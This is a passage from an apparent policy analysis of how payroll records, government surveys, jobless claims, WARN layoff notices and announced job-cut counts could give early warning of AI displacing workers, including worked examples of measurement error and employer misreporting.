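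Meng and Chen note that the government's household survey for October 2025 was never carried out. Payroll processors kept running because people still had to be paid. Axios' *The real trouble with the Fed's jobs data turmoil* (2025) argues, however, that private companies have conflicting goals and can't replace official statistics, which is true of any single company.

Stanford's access also depends on an agreement with ADP, which may review the study to prevent the release of confidential information. ADP is a corporate member of the lab's affiliate programme and sponsors an unrelated project there. None of this shows that ADP influenced the results. Other researchers can check the published totals and the code, but they can't repeat the whole analysis because they can't obtain the individual records. ADP removes employers' names, so the economists can't tell which firms in the sample had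 adopted AI.

A law could make this access more secure, for example by requiring large payroll processors to send anonymised totals by age and occupation to a statistical agency each month. Employers would not have to report anything about AI, and a company could no longer end the series because it disliked how someone had used it.

### How hard would payroll records be to falsify?

Payroll entries are expensive to fake because each one triggers a payment. Filling all 37,000 missing jobs in Stanford's sample with invented employees, at an assumed $50,000 each, would cost about $1.9 billion a year. Faking a fall in employment would be just as hard, because real employees would notice if they weren't paid.

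Job titles are much easier to change. An employer could call a junior accountant an "operations associate" without affecting anyone's pay or tax, and ADP might then assign the job to a less exposed occupation. Most employers would have no reason to do this deliberately, but a fashion for new titles could have the same effect. If new titles moved 5 per cent of young workers from the exposed group to the less exposed group without changing their work, the exposed group would appear to shrink by 5 per cent and the less exposed group, which is smaller, would appear to grow by about 7 per cent. The measured shortfall would be 11 per cent.

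Comparing the same workers before and after their job titles change could reveal much of this. It would not help with new hires, the group in which the gap arose, because they have no earlier title at the firm.

Employers can also move work off the payroll legally. If a firm replaced its trainees with contractors or staff at a foreign office, its payroll would look the same as if AI had taken over their work.

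## What do tax filings and jobless claims add, and how late do they arrive?

Nearly every American employer must report its payroll to the state every quarter, because the reports determine what it owes for unemployment insurance. These wage records cover many firms that ADP's sample misses, and an employer can't legally withhold them. But the government takes months to turn them into statistics. In the meantime, it relies on weekly counts of people claiming unemployment benefits and on two monthly surveys.

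| Source | Coverage | Lag | Later revisions | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment claims | People who apply for benefit | 5 days | Small, the next week | Not in the weekly totals |
| Household survey | About 60,000 eligible households | About 3 weeks | No full count to check it against | Yes, but few people in each |
| Employer survey | Employers with about 26% of jobs | About 3 weeks | Two in the next two months, then yearly | No |
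| Quarterly tax count | About 97% of jobs | About 5 months after the quarter ends | Up to four | No |
| Linked wage records | Most employees, followed from job to job | 4 to 6 months | With each release | No, though some states collect it |

*What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) covers these sources and several slower ones. A yearly survey of employers records detailed occupations but not workers' ages, and its results take about six months to arrive. Federal income-tax records include independent contractors, whom wage records leave out, but take one to two years to reach researchers.

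### Weekly claims

In the week to 28 November 2026, 181,000 Americans filed new claims for unemployment benefit, the fewest since May 1969, according to ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026). The labour force has roughly doubled since then, so new claims are now a smaller share of it. Seasonal adjustment is unreliable around Thanksgiving, but the four-week average was also low, at 194,000, and no week in 2026 had exceeded 230,000.

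This is strong evidence against a wave of mass layoffs, which would show up in claims within a week or two, but weaker evidence against a slow loss of jobs. If AI caused 10,000 extra layoffs a week and half of those laid off claimed benefit, weekly new claims would be 5,000 higher, which is less than the fall of 8,000 in the last week of November. After a year, 520,000 people would have lost their jobs to AI, but new claims would be only about 2.6 per cent higher than otherwise.

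Jobless claims give no warning when a firm stops hiring without dismissing anyone, and the graduates it would have hired generally haven't earned enough to qualify for benefits.

Many people who have lost a job don't appear in the claims figures either. Contractors are generally ineligible, and others have used up their benefits. Beech adds that some eligible workers don't know they qualify and some employers discourage claims to keep their own taxes down. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has estimated that in some years most unemployed people did not apply. 金融界's *美国首次申领失业救济人数在假日周降至1960年代以来最低* (2026), a Chinese news report on the latest release, gives 1.73 million continuing claims for the week to 21 November. About 6.9 million Americans were unemployed that month, so only about a quarter of them were claiming.

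States also compile monthly figures on claimants' occupations, which are more useful for tracking AI. But in those figures, the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to language models began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. An alarm based on these figures would have had the same problem as one based on ADP's payrolls.

### Two monthly surveys

The household survey can count a graduate whom no firm has hired, because it includes anyone without a job who has looked for one in the past month. It also records age and occupation, but its estimates are imprecise. Until April 2025, BLS required the survey to be precise enough that a monthly change of 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate would be statistically significant. It then relaxed the requirement to 0.3 points, according to GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), a report by the office that audits federal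 agencies for Congress.

The survey must be able to detect a change of 0.3 points in the unemployment rate, or about half a million people. The shortfall in young workers' employment in ADP's records would amount to about 25,000 jobs a month across the private sector. Even if everyone affected kept looking for work, the unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.015 points a month, a twentieth of that threshold.

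The employer survey asks about 119,000 businesses and government agencies how many people they paid in the period that includes the 12th of the month. BLS publishes its first estimate about three weeks later, when some replies are still missing, and revises it in each of the next two months. It then corrects the figures against the tax count. GAO gives the successive estimates of job growth in July 2023:

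| Published | Estimated growth in July 2023 |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | 187,000 |
| September 2023 | 157,000 |
| October 2023 | 236,000 |
| February 2024 | 184,000 |
| February 2025 | 148,000 |

The final figure came 18 months after the first and was a fifth lower. Job growth looked healthy in every version, but when growth is slow, a revision can remove nearly all of it. On 4 December 2026 BLS cut its estimate for September from 60,000 new jobs to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The first estimate for November showed a loss of 6,000 jobs, while economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The margin of error for a monthly change is about 130,000, so the November estimate could reflect either growth or a considerable loss.

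New and failing companies are also hard to count. A new business can't enter the sample until at least a year after it hires its first employee, and one that closes stops replying. BLS estimates their net effect on employment partly from the growth of the firms that reply and partly from a statistical model. In *Measuring Payroll Employment*, Decker (2026) calculates that the model accounted for more than 70 per cent of the private job growth first published for the year to March 2025. Decker, an economist at the Federal Reserve, considers the model impressively accurate overall.

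The model's accuracy depends on past patterns continuing. If start-ups built around AI drove older companies out of business, as in Barr's "jobless boom", closures could destroy more jobs than usual while new firms created fewer. Only the surviving companies would reply to the survey. Since February 2026 the model has also used each month's replies, which should help when the survivors are cutting jobs too, but not when they are doing well at the expense of closed firms.

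### The yearly correction

In its annual benchmark revision, BLS replaces its survey estimate of March employment with a nearly complete count, drawn mainly from employers' unemployment-insurance reports. It publishes a preliminary figure in August or September and applies the final one the following February. The earlier preliminary figures in the table come from American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026), and the final ones come from BLS (2025) and BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026).

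| Employment in March | Preliminary revision | Final revision |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 (−0.4%) |
| 2025 | −911,000 | −862,000 (−0.5%) |
| 2026 | −79,000 (−0.1%) | Due in February 2027 |

Reuters (2026) reported that the 2025 correction reduced the estimate of jobs added during that year from 584,000 to 181,000. Until February 2026, anyone relying on the monthly figures would have thought employment was growing about three times as fast as it was.

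The overall revision for 2026 was small, but the errors were bigger in the industries most relevant to AI. According to BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), the survey had underestimated employment in the information sector, which includes software publishing, by 87,000 jobs, or 3 per cent. Two years earlier it had overestimated employment in the same sector by 63,000, or 2.1 per cent. An underestimate like the one for 2026 could make steady employment look like a 3 per cent fall and set off a false alarm, while an overestimate like the earlier one could hide a real fall of 2 per cent.

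It is also hard to tell from the correction when a change began. BLS assumes the error built up evenly over the year and spreads it across those months. Suppose AI eliminated 600,000 jobs in January and the survey missed all of them. The correction would subtract 50,000 from growth in every month from the previous April to March. The revised figures would show a gradual slowdown that began nine months before the layoffs, and an economist might conclude AI couldn't have caused it.

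The tax count would show the correct month of the loss, because it gives employment for each month, but it is published late. Berger (2026), in *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate*, noted on 27 August that the employer survey already ran to July 2026 while the tax count stopped at December 2025. The next day BLS released the count for January to March, when those figures were five to seven months old.

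### Why the surveys are getting less precise

GAO found that between 2015 and 2025 the response rate fell from 87 to 69 per cent for the household survey and from 62 to 42 per cent for the employer survey. Winter storms reduced the household rate to 64.3 per cent in January 2026, according to Wichita Liberty's *January 2026 Jobs Report* (2026).

If the people and firms that don't reply were a random selection, standard errors would rise only modestly, by about 12 per cent for the household survey and 21 per cent for the employer survey with the same number of households or employers in the sample. A larger sample could make up for that.

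It could not correct for a difference between those who reply and those who don't. Suppose half of all firms expand by 1 per cent in a year and the other half, of the same size, shrink by 1 per cent. Total employment doesn't change. If 50 per cent of the growing firms reply but only 34 per cent of the shrinking ones, the overall response rate is 42 per cent, and the survey shows growth of

(0.50 × 1% − 0.34 × 1%) ÷ 0.84 ≈ 0.19%.

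That is about 250,000 private-sector jobs that don't exist. Firms replacing staff with AI might be more or less willing to reply than others, and that difference would determine the direction of the error.

Decker finds signs that the employer survey has become less accurate. Between 2015 and 2019, the first and third estimates of private employment differed by an average of 0.028 per cent, or about 38,000 jobs at the current size of the private sector. From 2020 to 2025 the average was 0.065 per cent, or about 88,000. Changes in seasonal adjustment explain much of the increase up to 2024, but in 2025 they explained less than a tenth of the revisions. Most of the rest came from new information such as late replies.

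Errors in the model that estimates business openings and closures accounted for an average of 82 per cent of the large benchmark revisions of 2009, 2010 and 2012, but only 14 per cent of the March 2025 revision. Most of the 2025 revision came from other errors, chiefly because firms didn't reply or gave replies that didn't match their tax records.

Decker still regards the survey as highly accurate for its purpose. Benchmark revisions have averaged about 0.3 per cent of private employment since 2004, less than half the average revision to GDP. That is accurate enough to track a recession that destroys millions of jobs, but an early warning of AI's effects would have to detect a much smaller change.

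People outside the government can't fully judge how much missing survey replies have harmed the data. Studies of the household survey found little bias in the unemployment rate, but GAO notes that those studies go no later than 2021. BLS had not released its assessments of the employer survey, and GAO recommended that it publish one.

Governments could get more replies by requiring employers to answer the survey. Five states, including Ohio, already do, so the accounting firm would have to reply if BLS selected it. Governments could also expand the survey. In 2015 BLS estimated that adding 85,000 employer accounts would cost $16 million a year, or about $190 per account.

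Tax records could also arrive much faster. American employers withhold income tax from each pay cheque and send it to the Internal Revenue Service. Decker points to Australia, where the statistical agency used similar data to publish weekly payroll figures from January 2020 to March 2025. A weekly American series could cover far more employers than ADP does, but it would need data on age and occupation to show what happened to junior accountants.

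### A shutdown and a dismissal

The federal shutdown of October 2025 left a permanent gap in the household survey, because interviewers can't reliably ask people later what they were doing in a particular week. Decker left the employer survey's figures for September through December out of part of the analysis because the shutdown had distorted how they were collected and revised. Another shutdown delayed the January 2026 jobs report to 11 February, according to RSM's *market minute the upcoming benchmark revisions to jobs data* (2026).

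A federal shutdown can delay the publication of wage records, but it doesn't stop their collection, because employers file them with the states. The states kept operating during the 2025 shutdown, so the tax count covers that October like any other month. If AI had started to displace workers then, economists could have found the change afterwards, but too late for a warning.

The surveys had come under political pressure before the shutdown. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of BLS, Erika McEntarfer, alleging that its figures were "rigged" for political reasons. American Action Forum, a centre-right research group, notes that Trump offered no evidence of manipulation and pointed instead to large revisions. A month later, when BLS announced the preliminary revision of 911,000 jobs, the administration called the agency "broken".

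Large revisions are poor evidence of rigging, since late replies and new tax records routinely produce them. Revisions would also make rigging difficult, because an official who invented 500,000 jobs would have to explain why they were missing from the wage records of 50 states a few months later.

Political pressure could do more damage by discouraging bad news. An official who expects to be fired over a large revision has a reason to postpone it, or to stop publishing a detailed series that often needs correcting. In 2025 the Labor and Commerce Departments also abolished three outside expert committees that advised BLS, and GAO found that the agency had no plan to replace their advice. This doesn't show that anyone has altered a figure. But these agencies might have to warn that AI is destroying jobs, and a government could find that warning unwelcome.

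### What linked wage records show

The Census Bureau uses Social Security numbers to link each worker's wage records over time, which shows when someone starts a job, leaves it and finds another. Other government files supply the worker's age, so economists can look for falling youth employment across nearly all employers instead of only one company's clients.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, as Meng and Chen did. The series doesn't record occupation, so the study compared industries within each state. It sorted the state-industry combinations into five groups by AI exposure and tracked the employment of workers aged 22 to 24. After statistical adjustments, their employment fell by 12 per cent in the most exposed group over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release, but stayed stable in less exposed industries.

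As in the payroll study, the cause was mainly a fall in hiring, which began immediately after ChatGPT's release. The link with AI exposure appeared across most sectors. These findings weaken the objection that the ADP results reflect an unusual set of clients. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes the patterns by age and industry in the two sources as broadly consistent.

By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but Tucker attributes this to a fall in the number of young workers already employed, which is the base for calculating the rate. If an industry has 100 young workers and hires 30 a year, its hiring rate is 30 per cent. If employment falls to 88, it needs only about 26 hires to reach the same rate. Someone who looked only at hiring rates could therefore have concluded too soon that the problem was over.

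As with the ADP results, the timing of the decline weakens the case that AI caused it. When Tucker also compared young workers with older ones in the same industries, some trends appeared to have shifted around the start of the pandemic. But hiring to replace young workers who had left dropped abruptly when ChatGPT came out, which a gradual trend can't easily explain.

Tucker also tested whether interest rates were responsible. Industries with high AI exposure were not especially sensitive to unexpected rate changes. Even so, these changes might explain up to about 3 percentage points of the 12-point relative fall in young people's employment, but they did not explain the rapid fall in hiring.

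### Linking AI use to pay in Denmark

Tucker's measure estimates AI exposure for a whole industry, so it can't show whether the firms that stopped hiring were the ones using AI. Danish records make it possible to check, because employers report pay and hours every month and researchers can connect those reports to surveys of named workers.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces about their use of AI. They matched the answers to administrative records, as Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes, and compared how pay and hours changed after chatbots arrived between workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use and workers whose employers didn't.

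They found no significant effect on either in any of the 11 occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. Users reported saving only around 3 per cent of their working time, which helps explain the result. The study is much better evidence about AI's effect on existing staff than a comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations, because it measures who used the technology.

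The Danish evidence is less informative about early warning. The surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks alone. They also reached only people who already had jobs in these occupations, so they would have missed a trainee whom an accounting firm decided not to hire. The researchers also found that changes in employment didn't depend on whether a firm encouraged AI, which addresses that problem more directly. Danish firms might still behave differently from American ones.

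The United States has the wage records for a similar study but doesn't link them to AI use. Beech notes that federal surveys mostly ask firms yes-or-no questions about AI, and that the answers aren't linked to what happened to the firms' workers.

### Adding job titles and hours

Beech reports that a growing number of states ask for job titles, hours or the place of work in their wage records. Alaska and Washington collect occupations, for example, and Oregon and Minnesota collect hours. If every state collected occupations, economists could follow young accountants at nearly all employers without depending on ADP.

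The gain could be large. Suppose 40 per cent of an industry's young workers are in exposed occupations, and AI reduces employment in those jobs by 19 per cent, the shortfall in ADP's records. If nothing else changes, the industry's total youth employment falls by

0.40 × 19% = 7.6%.

Suppose also that other causes make both figures vary with a standard deviation of 4 per cent. An alarm set at a fall of 8 per cent would give a false alarm about 2 per cent of the time. It would detect the real change 46 per cent of the time in the industry figures and more than 99 per cent of the time in the occupation figures. Figures for single occupations would probably vary more, but even with twice the standard deviation, an alarm with the same false-alarm rate would detect the change about 65 per cent of the time.

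Adding hours to wage records would also show whether pay fell because people worked less or because their hourly rate was cut. If a firm cut its trainees from 40 hours a week to 30 at the same hourly rate, today's records would show a 25 per cent fall in pay, just as they would if the firm had kept the hours and cut the rate by 25 per cent. AI might lead to either, but only the cut in hours means that the firm needed less work from its trainees.

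There is no reliable national estimate of what it would cost to add job titles and hours to employers' filings. Most employers already have both in their payroll software, so the extra reporting should be cheap once the software can export the data. Small firms that file by hand would have more work. States would have to change the old computer systems they struggled to pay benefits with during the pandemic, and someone would have to match millions of inconsistent job titles to standard occupations.

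Newly added fields also have no past data for comparison. Washington began collecting occupations only in late 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's release, so its records can't show what was normal beforehand. A state that started in 2027 would need several years of data to learn how much junior employment usually varies, which is a reason to start soon even though the data would be of limited use at first.

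Adding job titles to wage records would make it much clearer what had happened at the Ohio firm, but the linked data would still appear 12 to 14 months after the partners' decision. By then the firm would probably have advertised, or failed to advertise, for the next year's trainees.

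## Do employers report accurately when AI replaces workers?

None of these records shows why a job disappeared. Economists have had to infer the cause by comparing occupations, firms and years, while the partners of the Ohio firm could say what they decided in January. But an employer asked for the cause may knowingly misstate it, or answer honestly and be mistaken. Fines and audits can reduce deliberate misstatement, but not mistakes by employers who have no way of knowing the cause.

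### Reasons to exaggerate and to keep quiet

In early 2024, UPS chief executive Carol Tomé said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's 116-year history. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers (Fortune, 2024). UPS had reason to make both statements, since the first would have appealed to investors and the second to staff.

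Employers have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down AI's role in replacing workers. Exaggerating it, known as AI-washing, can make a company look innovative when the real problem is slow sales, earlier over-hiring or a change in government policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026). The agency adds that employers may play AI down because staff may resist new technology and politicians may tax it. New York State Senator Michelle Hinchey, for example, first wanted to tax companies that replaced workers with AI, but dropped the idea partly because it was unclear where the money should go, according to the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026).

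| Audience | What the employer may want | Likely effect on AI's stated role |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | To look efficient, or to excuse weak sales and over-hiring | Overstated |
| Buyers of the company's own AI products | To show that the products work | Overstated |
| Staff | Cooperation with new tools | Understated |
| Other customers | To reassure them that people still do the work | Understated |
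| Legislators and regulators | To avoid taxes, limits and further questions | Understated |

In a Resume.org survey cited in Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?*, nearly 60 per cent of US hiring managers said they emphasise AI's role when they explain job cuts or reduced hiring. Only 9 per cent said AI had fully replaced certain roles, but another 45 per cent said it had partly reduced their need for new hires, so the emphasis is not necessarily false.

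Individual cases are hard to judge from outside. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, cut its staff from about 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 and told shareholders that AI was the reason. Sceptics suspected ordinary cost-cutting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026). Block's later results may not show who is right, because an overstaffed company could also keep up its output with fewer people. Records of how much of the dismissed teams' work had shifted to AI would be better evidence.

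In its June 2026 annual filing with securities regulators, Oracle disclosed that its workforce had fallen by about 21,000 in a year and that adopting AI "has resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". The filing is more credible than a press statement because a false filing can bring legal penalties. But Oracle didn't say how many of the 21,000 jobs AI accounted for, so its statement would be true whether the number was 500 or 20,000.

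### New York's checkbox

In March 2025, New York's labour department added a box to the WARN form for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers who tick it must then name the technology. Because employers generally have to file 90 days before a large layoff, the answers could give useful notice.

By early 2026 New York had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none listed AI as the reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* The employers that filed included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all discussed adopting AI (HR Grapevine, *WARN filings*, 2026). *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, December 2026) still gave this first-year result, though a few employers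 may have cited AI since.

The result is more surprising because the wording covers any automation. An employer that had replaced cashiers with self-service tills should also have ticked the box.

Employers may not have understood what the state wanted. They may wonder whether they have to answer the question, because the legislature never added it to the WARN law itself, according to the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025), however, calls the checkbox mandatory. Employers may also be unsure what counts as automation, or whether it has to be the only cause of a layoff. New York's labour commissioner, Roberta Reardon, acknowledged before the change that defining an AI-related layoff would be a challenge.

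The form also misses many job losses. An employer with at least 50 staff must file if it lays off at least 250 people, or at least 25 who make up a third or more of a site's workforce. If the accounting firm moved its 400 staff to one New York office, it could lay off 100 of them without filing, as long as it didn't close a whole site or unit.

There is some evidence that AI really was causing few layoffs. The New York Fed surveyed firms in New York and northern New Jersey and found that very few had laid anyone off because of AI, although their use of it had risen notably. A firm has less reason to hide the truth in such a survey than on a notice to the state about a particular layoff, so the survey supports the low count from the notices. The survey also found that some firms had reduced hiring, which suggests that New York put its question on the wrong form, since a WARN notice records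 only dismissals.

### What a count of zero can show

Suppose each of the 162 employers had a 5 per cent chance of having a true case to report, independent of the others, and that every employer with a case ticked the box. The chance that nobody would tick it is

0.95^162 ≈ 0.00025,

or about 1 in 4,000. The calculation uses employers instead of notices because one employer can file several notices and would probably answer them all in the same way.

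It is therefore very unlikely that the true rate is 5 per cent and that employers report it honestly. But the result does little to show which part of that assumption is wrong, as other combinations of rate and honesty demonstrate.

| Employers with a true case | Share of those that tick the box | Chance of no ticks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 0.025% |
| 5% | Half | 1.7% |
| 5% | One in ten | 44% |
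| 1% | All | 20% |
| 0.5% | All | 44% |

A count of zero is equally likely whether 0.5 per cent of employers had a case and all of them reported it, or 5 per cent had a case and nine in ten of them hid it. If every employer reported honestly, the true rate was probably below about 1.8 per cent, because a higher rate would produce a count of zero less than one time in twenty.

It is also doubtful that the employers decided independently. Many employers take advice from the same few law firms, and if those firms recommend leaving the box blank, 162 blank boxes may reflect only a handful of decisions.

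Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, argue that AI will not cause mass layoffs once its capabilities pass some threshold. Their first piece of evidence, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), is New York's first year of disclosure, in which employers attributed no layoffs to AI. This is evidence against a wave of layoffs that employers openly blame on AI, but much weaker evidence about what caused the layoffs that took place.

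Audits could distinguish employers that had no AI-related layoffs from those that failed to report them. New York's labour department often contacts employers for more information and audits some of them, and an employment lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) suggested that officials could interview the dismissed staff. If 5 per cent of employers had replaced workers with AI and interviews always uncovered it, investigating 60 randomly chosen employers would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case. A state agency could easily investigate that many, and it would learn more from doing so than from another year of forms with the AI box left blank.

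### Announced job cuts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas is an outplacement firm, which employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. It also adds up the job cuts that US employers announce each month and groups them by the employer's stated reason. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023.

| January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
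| Cuts attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| AI's share | 4.7% | 20.6% |

The totals come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and the AI counts from Giella. AI's share may have risen partly because other cuts fell, especially in government, which announced roughly 300,000 in the first 11 months of 2025 and 23,794 in the same months of 2026. But excluding government cuts, the share still rose from about 6 to 21 per cent, so employers did blame AI much more often.

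Employers may have cited AI more often because it was replacing more people or because it had become a more acceptable explanation. Challenger doesn't try to distinguish between the two. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that Challenger's count reflects what employers announce and doesn't independently measure the cause. An economist at Lightcast told the magazine that labour data did not show AI replacing workers in large numbers.

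Challenger's monthly count of job cuts that employers attribute to AI is published quickly, with November's figures out on 3 December, but it is extremely noisy. The count averaged about 16,100 a month from January to July 2026, then only about 2,900 a month from August to October. In November it jumped to 20,992, more than 16 times October's figure, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. An alarm set at 10,000 cuts a month would probably have gone off early in the year, stopped in the autumn and gone off again in November, although AI kept improving throughout.

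A few large announcements can cause such jumps in announced job cuts. Procter & Gamble said in November that it planned to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, partly through automation. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their most since at least 2012. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, had more cuts than any other state. The plan gives years of notice, but the company could change it or reach its target by not replacing people who leave.

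November's announcements also came from a wider range of industries. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer products makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, a monthly record. We would expect this pattern if AI were spreading through the economy, but also if more employers were using it as an excuse for cuts.

Announcements cover only a small part of layoffs. In the first 11 months of 2026, announced cuts averaged about 14,500 a week, while roughly 200,000 people a week filed new claims for unemployment benefit. Small firms rarely announce layoffs, and larger ones may not announce all of theirs.

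### Why the two counts differ

New York's first year fell mostly in 2025, so its notices should be compared with Challenger's figure of 4.7 per cent for that year, not the 20.6 per cent for 2026. If New York had followed the national pattern, employers would have blamed automation for about 1,300 of the 28,300 layoffs. They blamed it for none, but the gap is much smaller than it would be using the 2026 figure. A few large companies may also have accounted for most of the layoffs blamed on AI nationally, in which case fewer than 5 per cent of employers would have had anything to report.

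| | New York's WARN notices | Challenger's count |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Large layoffs at sites in one state | Cuts announced by employers across the US |
| Timing | Usually 90 days before the layoff | At the announcement, sometimes years ahead |
| Main audience | State officials and the staff concerned | Investors and the press |
| How AI gets into the data | The employer ticks a box and names a technology | The employer mentions AI as a reason |
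| What it misses | Smaller layoffs and all reduced hiring | Cuts that nobody announces |

Both counts can be wrong about the same layoff. Suppose a bank dismisses 1,000 people, 600 because it has lost business and 400 because AI now does their work. It tells investors that AI has made it more efficient, but leaves the state's box blank because its lawyers regard lost business as the main cause. If Challenger attributed all 1,000 job cuts to AI, its count would be 600 too high, while New York would record none, which is 400 too low. The average of the two, 500, would be close to the true figure of 400 only because of the numbers chosen for this example.

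Other counts differ even more. By July 2026 SkillSyncer, another service that tracks layoffs, had recorded 267 rounds of job cuts, and employers had named AI or automation as a contributing cause in 56 per cent of them. Gallup found in June that only 1 per cent of laid-off workers considered AI the primary reason. But the first figure counts rounds of cuts with any mention of AI, while the second counts workers who gave it as the main cause. Workers may also not know why their employer chose them. Gallup noted that AI can make a reorganisation possible without anyone calling the resulting layoffs AI-driven.

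### When the honest answer is unclear

Even an honest employer may be unable to say how many jobs it cut because of AI. Suppose the Ohio firm loses a large client in the same year that it buys better AI. Either event alone would have led it to dismiss 5 people, but together they lead it to close a team of 20. Without the AI it would have dismissed only 5, so the AI made a difference of 15 jobs. By the same reasoning, the lost client also made a difference of 15. The two effects add up to 30, although only 20 people lost their jobs.

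The partners could truthfully report any number from 5 to 20 as AI's effect, depending on how they interpreted the question. They would report all 20 on a form covering layoffs caused "in whole or in part" by AI, but might report none if the form covered only layoffs with AI as the main cause. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that such ambiguity is normal. He says most AI tools make people more productive instead of directly replacing them, except in clear cases such as chatbots that replace customer support staff.

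### Layoffs blamed on work moving abroad

The US government has asked employers about the causes of layoffs before. In the early 2000s, the Bureau of Labor Statistics contacted employers after mass layoffs, defined as those that led to at least 50 claims for unemployment insurance, and asked for the reason. From 2004 to 2011, employers attributed an average of 11,000 layoffs a year to work moving out of the United States.

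Economists later compared changes in employment between industries that faced a large increase in imports from China and industries that didn't. They linked the imports to the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year over the same period, nearly seven times the employers' figure.

It would be wrong to conclude that employers hid six in seven of the job losses, because the two numbers measure different things.

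| | Employers' reports | Research on imports |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The employer's work moved abroad | Imports from China increased |
| Countries | Any | China |
| Industries | All those in the survey | Manufacturing |
| Job losses | Workers dismissed in mass layoffs | Overall fall in employment, including small layoffs and jobs never filled |
| Source of the cause | The employer's own explanation | A statistical comparison between industries |

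Some layoffs belong only in the first column, such as those at a call centre that moved to India. Far more seem to belong only in the second. Suppose an American furniture maker loses customers to cheaper Chinese tables, dismisses 60 people and tells the government that demand has fallen. Its answer is correct, since it hasn't moved any work abroad, but imports caused all 60 layoffs.

The furniture maker might see the Chinese tables in the shops, but the effect of AI on a competitor's costs is harder to see. Suppose a rival accounting firm uses AI to cut its prices and takes a fifth of the Ohio firm's clients. The Ohio firm dismisses 80 people and blames lost business. The rival hires 30 people to serve its new clients and truthfully reports that AI has increased its staff. The two firms now have 50 fewer jobs between them, but an official who added up their answers would conclude that AI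 had created 30 jobs.

A firm's customers can have the same effect. If a bank started using AI to check its own accounts, it might cancel its contract with the Ohio firm. The bank would have no layoffs to report, and the accountants might never learn why it left.

These examples suggest that employers' reports could become less complete as AI's effect grows, which is the kind of change an early warning is meant to catch. While companies use AI mainly to reduce their own staff, honest employers can report much of the effect. But if companies built around AI take customers from older ones, nearly all the layoffs will happen at firms that blame something else. The Congressional Research Service draws a similar lesson from the China case and recommends measuring how firms adopt technology, how it changes people's tasks, and how employment changes by occupation.

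### The Census Bureau's business survey

The government's main source on the first of these is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It samples about 1.2 million businesses in six groups. Each business receives a questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year, and the bureau publishes results every two weeks. Unlike WARN notices or statements to investors, the answers are confidential, so a company can't use them to impress anyone and has little to fear from them.

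The share of businesses using AI in at least one business function ranged from 17 to 20 per cent between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It was 19.8 per cent in the period that ended on 3 May. Use was highest in the information sector (39.7 per cent) and in finance and insurance (33.9 per cent), and was around 14 per cent in retail. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37 per cent used AI.

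Other surveys give much higher figures than the Census. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of about 18 per cent for the end of 2025 with 41 per cent in a survey of individuals about their own use of generative AI at work, and 78 per cent in a survey of senior business leaders. Staff may use AI even if their firm has not formally adopted it. Weighting also affects the figure, because most American businesses are tiny. When Census economists weighted firms by number of employees, the rate rose from 18 to 32 per cent.

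From November 2025 the bureau also asked firms what AI had changed. Only 2 per cent of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on the answers. Two thirds of AI users said that it only helped people with their tasks. Among the firms that had used AI to replace tasks, 71 per cent had replaced only a small number.

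These answers could cover cases that New York's form misses. If the Ohio firm took part the winter after it stopped hiring trainees, it could report that AI had reduced its staff even though it had dismissed nobody. But the 2 per cent is a share of firms, so a firm that had lost one post and a firm that had lost 10,000 would count equally.

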